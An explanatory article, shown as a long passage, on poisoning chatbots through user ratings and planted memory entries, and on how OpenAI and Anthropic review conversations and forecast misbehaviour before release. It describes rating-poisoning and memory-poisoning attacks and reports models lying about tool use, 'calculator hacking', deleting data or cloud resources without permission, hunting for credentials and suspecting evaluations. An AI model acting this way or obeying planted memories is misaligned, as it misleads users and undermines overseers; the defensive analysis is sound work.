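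Hillel and colleagues also tested whether honest feedback dilutes the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Without poisoning, it did so 34% of the time, because small models often guess wrongly on such questions, so the attack added 39 percentage points. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while ratings on other subjects do little to push it back.

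If this holds at larger scales, a popular service would not be safe just because it collects many ratings. But a hundred ratings would have been about 0.1% of the BlenderBot 3 total, and the lowest share tested was about 1%. Nobody has shown that the attack works at the lower share.

### Why the attack may be weaker in practice

A model can much more easily be led to choose a false statement from a pair than to volunteer one. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even when 2,000 of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it repeated the false content in 16% of answers. Supplying half of all ratings would require a very determined attacker or a very small service.

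The insecure code was an exception. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, it appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote freely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does sometimes than to overturn its existing knowledge. If so, a rival might find it easier to make the shop's chatbot recommend a different brand of kettle than invent a safety recall.

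The training method also made a large difference. The main results come from KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the paper reports 11% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%.

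The researchers did not attack a live service, and commercial developers may have filters that outsiders cannot test. GPT-5 produced the attacker's statement in 43% of 150 trials, which shows that a stronger model can supply an answer for an attacker to rate, but not that training on the ratings would change GPT-5. The researchers also did not test a chatbot that receives company documents with every question. Such a chatbot might follow the documents instead of the false claim.

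Earlier attacks on feedback mostly required more access than an ordinary user has. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers that unlock harmful behaviour. Hillel and colleagues list it among the attacks that need a privileged position in the training process. Security researchers now see ordinary users as a serious threat too. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, lists coordinated thumbs-up ratings as a way to shift a model gradually without breaking into the company that runs it.

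### Defences and their costs

An operator first needs a record of which account rated which answer, with the time, the full request and the model version. It can then remove one attacker's ratings and retrain the model. Without the record, it can only keep all the ratings or discard them all. Keeping the record reduces users' privacy, because the operator must link conversations to accounts. It could replace names with codes and destroy the key linking them after a few months, but attacks discovered later would then be harder to undo.

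Trust scores use this record, but a patient attacker can earn trust. Someone who gives nine honest ratings for every false one disagrees with the checking model only about 10% of the time. Submitting 100 false ratings this way takes 1,000 ratings in all, so a cap on ratings per account helps.

To test caps against many accounts, suppose 1,000 honest customers of the kettle shop give 2,000 ratings, with 900 rating once and 100 rating 11 times. An attacker wants to add 500 false ratings, either from one account or spread evenly over 50.

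| Cap per account | Honest ratings kept | False ratings from 1 account | False ratings from 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 10 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |

A cap of ten stops the lone attacker almost completely and discards only 5% of the shop's honest ratings, but it does nothing against 50 accounts. A cap of two discards 45% of the honest ratings and still lets those accounts submit 100 false ones, as many as Hillel and colleagues needed in their false-news test. Lowering the cap further would mostly discard ratings from helpful customers, because the attacker can open more accounts. Making accounts harder to obtain would work better. For example, the shop could count only ratings from people who have bought something, though it would then lose feedback from people still deciding what to buy.

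A limit on the total weight of all ratings about one claim works however many accounts the attacker has. To apply it, the operator must group similar conversations. Software can convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then cluster requests with similar numbers. This would expose 50 accounts that sent nearly the same text. Clustering requests is less reliable if the attacker varies the wording, and Hillel and colleagues found that attacks using a mixture of wordings worked at least as well as those using one. Clustering the answers is more promising, since the attacker must keep rewarding the same claim. Honest customers also form clusters, for instance after a real recall, so a large cluster is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

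**Scripted answers** are another warning sign. If a user has told the chatbot what to say, a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the chatbot answers well. An AI judge could exclude the rating when the request already contained the answer's main claim. An operator could limit this rule to factual statements about products, prices and policies, because it would otherwise remove ratings on translations and edited letters, which are supposed to repeat the user's material. The rule would still miss an attacker who waits for the chatbot to make a mistake on its own and then gives that answer a thumbs-up.

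**Holding each batch for review** gives people a chance to notice what the software missed. If 100 ratings in a batch of 10,100 are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has an 86% chance of including at least one. However, the reviewer would see only about two, and a single thumbs-up on a false answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Starting with the largest clusters and the newest accounts is a better use of the reviewer's time. Holding batches also delays improvements based on honest complaints.

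Deleting the toxic examples a filter finds may not be enough to stop a chatbot from learning toxic replies. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-Chat on 40,000 examples of conversation, 12,000 of them toxic. The chatbot gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages, compared with 8.8% after training on clean data. Deleting the examples flagged by their best filter reduced the rate only to 28.2%, because the examples it missed were still in the training set. Replacing each flagged reply with a polite stock answer instead reduced the rate to 0.9%.

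Stock answers can make a chatbot dull. Replies written to suit each conversation were more coherent but left toxicity at 7.1%, or 27.5% when a weaker filter chose which examples to replace. Adding DPO training that favoured the replacements over the toxic originals cut the 27.5% to 15.4%. In one test, the complete process took about twice as much computing time as ordinary training, not counting the time to write the replacements. A shop could adapt the idea by pairing a suspicious question about its guarantee with the correct answer from its policy.

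**Testing the update on the claims in its own feedback** checks the update's effect directly. The operator lists the factual claims in answers that received a thumbs-up, writes neutral questions about them, and puts the questions to the old and new versions. If a false claim rose from 5% to 65% of answers, 15 answers from each version would normally be enough to reveal it. A rise from 5% to 16% would take about 120 from each. The test should include both open and multiple-choice questions, since the false claims in Hillel and colleagues' experiments showed up much more readily in multiple-choice answers.

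A large batch may contain thousands of claims, and testing them all would produce many false alarms, so it makes sense to start with claims that appear in suspicious clusters or contradict company documents. If the test finds a planted claim, the operator can keep the old version running, remove the ratings behind the claim and retrain.

### Manipulated memory

Many assistants now store facts and preferences between conversations and add them to later requests. A false entry can influence answers as soon as the assistant retrieves it, even without ratings or retraining. It usually affects one person or organisation, whereas poisoned preference tuning would change the model for everyone.

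Companies are already trying to exploit this for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts from 31 companies in links it saw in email traffic. Typically, the link was attached to a button offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and some used free tools made for the purpose.

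Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not show how many memories changed. The effect varied between assistants, and some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred when Microsoft tested it. Still, Microsoft warns that planted entries could bias advice on health or money. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers consider AI at risk from memory poisoning.

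TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary requests. In tests, it planted its records in agents' memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that these results come largely from idealised conditions.

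*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten AI agents and found that poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of their answers towards the attacker's target. The same agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly without poisoned memories, so performing well under normal conditions did not show that they were safe from the attack. Cleaning the memory reduced the attack's success rate to 27% overall, but only to 37% at the hardest level. Entries from tools or other agents did more damage than entries from the user's messages.

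Restricting what an assistant stores can also make it less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more openings. According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint proposes a compromise in which the assistant would store each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user had confirmed it. If a new entry contradicted an old one, the assistant would ask the user before saving it. This should catch a changed support number, but not a false claim on a new subject, because no stored entry would contradict it. Users who are asked too often may also approve entries without reading them.

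Users can also inspect the memory. In 2022, BlenderBot 3 let people see what it had stored about them, and Microsoft advises users of current assistants to delete entries they do not recognise. Companies can search their link records for addresses that open an AI assistant with a request containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This finds people who may have clicked such a link, but not instructions hidden in documents.

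The delay between planting a false memory entry and the chatbot using it makes the cause of a bad answer hard to find. In 2,614 simulated attacks described in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, entries that shifted behaviour slowly or took effect only after a trigger could pass checks that examined each step separately. *MemAudit* (2026) therefore works backwards from a bad answer to the stored memories that caused it. If the trace of each answer lists the memories it used, the operator can delete the false entry and find every other answer that relied on it.

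## How OpenAI and Anthropic review past conversations

Developers can trace a bad answer to its cause only after someone has noticed it. OpenAI and Anthropic also examine stored conversations in bulk to measure how often their chatbots go wrong and to find faults nobody has reported. In addition, OpenAI replays old conversations with models it has not yet released.

### Factual errors on typical questions

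When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for the kinds of questions people really ask ChatGPT. It took prompts representative of real conversations, collected each model's answers with web browsing switched on, and passed them to an AI judge that could also search the web. The judge picked out the factual claims and marked minor and major errors. A groundedness check compares an answer with a company's own documents, whereas this judge looked for evidence anywhere online. OpenAI reported these results:

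| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, standard model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows correct claims per answer, because a model can avoid errors by saying very little. GPT-5 Thinking made almost as many correct claims per answer as o3, so brevity does not explain its lower error rate. The standard GPT-5 made about 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, which may explain a small part of why fewer of its answers had a major error.

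To test the judge, OpenAI had people check claims that the judge had extracted. They agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. That is plausible, but the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were wrong. If 10% were, a judge that marked every claim correct would agree with perfect human checkers 90% of the time. The people also saw only the extracted claims, so the test could not reveal errors in claims that the judge had failed to extract.

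Disagreement on one claim in four is larger than any gap between models in the table, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The ranking is more reliable if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's answers.

The choice of questions also has a large effect on measured error rates. On typical questions with browsing, GPT-5 Thinking made about two-thirds fewer errors than o3. On SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions used in the probe experiments, GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers 40% of the time without web access, and o3 46%. Those scores alone would make GPT-5 Thinking look very unreliable and barely better than o3.

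### Why the newer figures do not compare

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) repeated the measurement for GPT-5.2. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events. Based on the card's charts, the website Aigazine put the overall share of incorrect claims at 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking.

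Four months earlier, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 Thinking had been 4.5%. Yet by Aigazine's reading, the share of the same model's answers with a major error had risen from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the judge or the way it counted claims. Rates from different cards are therefore not comparable, even for one model.

In 2026 OpenAI made a bigger change to the test. Its system cards for GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6 Astra in September measure hallucination in conversations where users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so they can't be compared with the 4.5%.

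The relative improvements also need careful interpretation. The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law. Testing on flagged conversations favours new models because those conversations were selected for old models' mistakes. Suppose two models each get a different 10% of questions wrong and always repeat their mistakes. On the questions that the first model's users flagged, it would score 0% and the second model 100%, although they are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's test draws on several earlier models, so the real bias is probably much smaller, but its size is unknown.

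Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. An operator choosing a model would find a few hundred graded answers to its own customers' questions more useful than any of these percentages.

### Looking for conversations that turn sour

An error rate covers only the kinds of error the judge is looking for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for kinds it has not thought of. The method relies on users reacting when a chatbot fails them, which they sometimes do without realising it has failed.

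AI judges search stored ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. For each one, a judge assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. The judge describes any fault, quotes the evidence and estimates the effect on the user. Software then clusters these diagnoses to find common themes.

In one conversation, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and confidently named a different, weaker earthquake far away. The user questioned the answer several times, but ChatGPT kept insisting on it and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. In another conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without specifying whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed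 the rows, with no warning or backup, and the user then reported that all their data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the code might have approved it, because only the user's reply revealed the mistake.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That makes them a good place to look for violations, but most may still be in other conversations. For example, if the mood worsened in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, reviewing only those 5,000 would cover 100 violations and miss 950.

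As with ratings, a user who never notices an error usually leaves no sign of it. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users appeared not to notice, but these were in conversations where the mood had dropped anyway. The search is especially likely to miss flattery, which tends to improve the user's mood, so it would probably have missed much of what was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

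OpenAI compared the judges with human experts on a test set that mixed real conversations with ones testers wrote to provoke bad behaviour. Each judge rated the severity of a fault from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to the experts', followed by those of o3 and then o1, an older reasoning model. The judges ranked in the same order on F1, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The improvement came mainly from better recall. OpenAI deliberately included more faults in the test set than occur in normal traffic, so the judges' precision would be lower on live conversations.

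Sheahan also had the judges compare conversations from different models without telling them what to expect. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but less likely to make untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. Users and OpenAI's own tests had already shown the same differences. This check confirms that the method can recover known differences, which is encouraging, but finding unknown ones is harder.

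Sheahan says that OpenAI uses mood only to guide the search and does not train models to improve mood. Such training could bring back the flattery of the GPT-4o update.

### Clio's summaries

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in December 2024, is designed to show patterns across many conversations without exposing individual ones. Claude first reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language, the number of turns and what the user wanted. It is instructed to leave out names and other private details. Clio then groups the descriptions by meaning.

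Claude next writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups with too few separate users or conversations, because a very small group could identify one person. Claude then checks the remaining summaries for identifying information and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For the shop, a broad group about broken appliances might contain a narrower one about kettles just outside their guarantee. In ordinary use, Anthropic's analysts see the titles, summaries and counts instead of the conversations.

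Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. The abuse was visible only in the pattern across accounts, because no single conversation looked like a violation.

A tool of this kind could help with the problem Anthropic had in 2025, when privacy rules kept engineers from reading the bad answers they were trying to explain. A new group of conversations about Thai words in English replies would have been a strong clue, and nobody would have had to read the conversations themselves. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare faults. Clio is also poor at finding plausible falsehoods. If the shop's chatbot wrongly confirmed 200 expired guarantees, the summary might read "customers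 ask about guarantees and receive confirmation", with no sign of the error.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Both kinds of search find faults that have already reached users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for them earlier, which the company calls Deployment Simulation. The details are in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had also worked on the earlier experiments with simulated users. The process has five steps:

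1. The software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. AI judges count how often each behaviour on the list occurs. These rates are the forecast for the new model.
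5. After release, the same judges grade the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. Software removed identifying information before the analysis. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use, and a shop that runs its own chatbot on an OpenAI model would have to replay its own logs to forecast that chatbot's behaviour.

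### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The median error was 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with the median error would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI's announcement gives the largest errors as roughly 10, but the paper reports one of 21. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

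| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which would be a very useful warning before a release. The fourth would have been misleading, because it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

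A simpler forecast is that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. Williams and colleagues' method beat this forecast on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and by their main statistical measure it was no better overall. It did better on behaviours that changed a lot, and was closer than the simpler forecast on eight of the 11 whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Large changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

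The replay method compares more favourably with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 large changes in forbidden content that both methods could have predicted. The replay method got the direction right for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for seven.

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, but the timing was slightly less strict than that suggests. The researchers registered a first set in early March, before the release, then improved the software and replaced the set on 20 April, when the model had been public for weeks. They did not look at the real results until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit.

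To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, a null test in which the replayed and real rates should match. Most of the largest errors appeared again, so they came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5. Changes in what users asked contributed less to the errors.

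OpenAI has since improved the software. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 in a null test with GPT-5.5. The company also now replays the same kind of conversation with both the old and new models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compares the two replays, so that any fault in the software affects both. The only significant changes it predicted were a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in bad mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. However, the improvements altered the measurements so much that OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. This is a loss, because repeated checks are needed to establish whether a forecasting method can be trusted.

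### Calculator hacking

The audit in step 3 has had one success, which was detecting what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period they studied. The audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the launch.

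The researchers ran this test after the fact on a fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that the audit would find something rarer. It does show an advantage of replaying real conversations. The new model produced calculator hacking when it answered the old conversations, so testers did not have to think of the behaviour in advance and the original conversations did not have to contain it.

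### Tools and the risk of real damage

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A web search today gives different results from the original search, and a file that the old model edited may no longer exist. Replaying can also be dangerous, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could delete or leak something during the safety test.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. To test this, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A separate model then saw the real and replayed versions side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of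 them. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

The shop's chatbot would need something similar on a small scale. If the shop changed its guarantee in May, replaying April's questions with the current documents would make a correct new answer look like drift. Keeping dated copies of the document index avoids this.

By September 2026 OpenAI was using the method on its strongest public model. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which its lower total does not show.

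### Whether a model can tell it is a replay

Because the prompts come from real users, a replay should be harder to recognise as a test. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, such as sets of programming or mathematics problems, the rate was 98.9% to 100%. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were testing ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

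Results for the newest model are less reassuring. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models produced the original conversations, so the 0.76% figure is not directly comparable. Excluding every task in which either model showed suspicion did not remove Astra's advantage, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. In the side-by-side comparison, the judge picked Astra's replay as the real version 42.6% of the time, so these replays were slightly easier to spot than the earlier ones.

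### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Its creators gathered the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic.

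Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's own data but still informative. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the chats were two or three years old.

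Outside researchers are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which helps OpenAI's judges tell a lie from an honest mistake. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's tests. For one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

WildChat works badly for long tasks and tasks that involve tools. Errors for the six behaviours most closely connected with such tasks were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

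Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers acknowledge may have favoured OpenAI's models. An outside group could repeat the comparison with a judge from a different company.

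### Faults too rare to appear in a sample

If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000). For a 95% chance, the sample size *n* must be roughly 3 / *p*, where *p* is the fault's frequency per conversation.

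| How often the fault occurs | Chance of at least one case in a million | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 300,000 |
| Once in 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
| Once in 10 million | 10% | 30 million |

If a service with hundreds of millions of users had 100 million conversations a day, even a fault this rare would occur about ten times daily.

Once a case is in the sample, the judge still has to detect it. If the judge detects 80% of cases, the required samples grow by a quarter. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a sample of a million, and a reviewer would have to find the one real case among them.

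For this reason, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would need at least ten examples to identify a new kind of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, they could therefore rule out only new behaviours that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if the audit never missed one that appeared ten times.

Williams and colleagues suggest drawing more of the sample from conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven selection. If a fault occurred once in ten million conversations, but only in the 1% about medicines, it would occur once in 100,000 of those. A sample of a million conversations about medicines would almost certainly include it. But the operator has to guess the right subject first.

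Replaying past conversations also can't test how a model answers questions that users never asked. If attackers had used ratings to plant a false safety claim about a new kettle, replaying conversations from before the kettle went on sale wouldn't reveal it. Each replay covers only one reply, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. OpenAI therefore still has testers attack its models and uses prompts written to provoke particular rare failures.

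## A logging and review plan for a live support chatbot

OpenAI can replay a million conversations before a release. A company with a single support chatbot has less traffic and far fewer staff, but it can log every conversation and read some of them each day. Suppose the kettle shop has grown and its chatbot now handles 20,000 conversations a day. The shop rents its model from a supplier and lets it search the shop's documents and look up orders. The chatbot, its error rates, its thresholds and its staff are all invented for this example.

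### One log record

On 1 December 2026, a customer asks whether a kettle that broke after 26 months is still covered. The chatbot searches the documents, looks up the order and replies that the two-year guarantee ended on 28 September, but the shop can repair the kettle for a fee. The table shows the log record for this answer. The middle column gives the matching field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data that programs record about their own operation.

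| Item | OpenTelemetry field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the step | 1 December 2026, 14:03:22 to 14:03:27 UTC |
| Customer | None | u-7f3a91 |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | c-20418 |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | support-large |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | support-large-2026-10-14 |
| System prompt | `gen_ai.prompt.name`, but none for the version | guarantee-help, version 41 |
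| Settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, but none for reasoning effort | 0.2, medium effort |
| Retrieved passages | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`, but none for the index date | guarantee-page-2 (score 0.91), repairs-page-1 (score 0.64), index of 30 November |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | order_lookup, bought 28 September 2024 |
| Question and answer | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Link to a restricted store |
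| Check results | `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | policy_support: pass; guarantee_date: pass |
| Rating | None | Thumbs-down at 14:04 |
| Server slice | `server.address`, in part | EU gateway, app release 5.2 |

The customer disliked a correct answer, which is why the record needs both check results and a rating. The customer's code is a pseudonym, but the shop keeps a list linking codes to accounts in a separate system, so it can still write to someone who received a wrong answer.

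The index date helps engineers tell whether the chatbot repeated an outdated page or invented a rule. It is harder to record which server handled a request, because `server.address` covers only the address that the shop's software called, and the supplier may pass the request to any of its own machines. A company using Claude in August 2025 could have logged every address and still not known which requests Anthropic had misrouted.

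### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Most of these names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A *span* records one step, such as a document search or a call to the model, and the spans for one request make up its trace. The conventions have separate span types for model calls, retrieval and tools. Another OpenTelemetry page, *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, defines an event for check results, with the check's name, score, label and explanation. The label is useful because a score of 1 might mean "relevant" in one tool and "not relevant" in another. Software can link the event to an answer through the answer's ID, so a reviewer can add a verdict days later.

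The wider list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version or for a user's rating. It does include `gen_ai.agent.version`, which the shop could update whenever it edits a prompt or changes a setting, though a separate field for the prompt's version would be clearer. The list may have grown since OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), writing on a software vendor's blog, reports that the repository still had no official release on 21 August.

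Unfinished conventions can cause false alarms. OpenTelemetry has replaced the field `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` with `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A chart that still counted the old field would drop to zero after a software upgrade, even though customers were still asking questions. To prevent this, OpenTelemetry recommends that existing logging tools keep the old names until the operator chooses the new ones. The shop should record which version of the conventions each log entry follows.

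By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the system prompt, the customer's messages and the chatbot's answers, since these can be sensitive and large. An operator can choose to record them in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release. For a live service with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span. Engineers can then study response times and error counts without access to customers' conversations.

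Some operators save money by keeping only a fraction of their traces, which they choose as each request begins. The choice can then depend on the model and the server address, but not on whether the answer will be wrong. The shop can afford to keep every trace, because at 50 kilobytes per conversation, a day's traces would fill one gigabyte.

### Who checks what, and when

At the workshops Rao and colleagues held for NIST, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether checks should run on a schedule or in response to events. The shop needs both kinds of check, since some faults build up gradually and others arrive with an update.

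| When | Checks | Who reads the results | What triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, before the customer sees the answer | Comparison with the policy for guarantees, refunds and prices; comparison of the purchase date with the guarantee period; filter for dangerous advice | Support staff take over if a rewritten answer also fails | Any dangerous repair advice |
| Hourly | Counts of blocked answers, empty searches, referrals to the telephone line, unexpected characters and model names, by slice; a one-token test for model changes | Engineer on call | A count outside its usual range for two hours in a row, or an unfamiliar model name |
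| Daily | AI judge grades every conversation from the day before; people read 200 random conversations and 100 that the judge flagged; fixed test set | Two reviewers, with totals for the support manager | Ten or more errors in the random 200, or a judge that flags over 7.5% of conversations |
| Weekly | Clusters of similar ratings; comparison of the judge with human labels | Reviewers and an engineer | Many thumbs-up for a claim that the documents contradict |
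| At each update | Fixed test set on the old and new versions, several runs each; then release to 10% of customers | Product manager | Any wrong guarantee period, or a drop larger than in the null test |

The hourly alert fires only after two unusual hours in a row because the engineer is watching many counts at once. Five counts in ten slices make 50 series. If each left its usual range by chance in 1% of hours, the engineer would receive 12 false alerts a day. Requiring two such hours in a row would reduce this to about one every eight days if the hours are independent. Real traffic won't fit these assumptions exactly, so the shop would have to adjust the ranges after a few weeks. An unfamiliar model name triggers an alert the first time it appears, because it is very unlikely to be noise.

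The plan has two reviewers because reading 300 conversations a day, at two minutes each, takes ten hours. Software removes names, addresses and order numbers before the reviewers see the text. The engineer normally sees everything except the text. Only the shop's privacy officer can look up the account behind a pseudonym, for example to send a correction.

### From an alert to a correction

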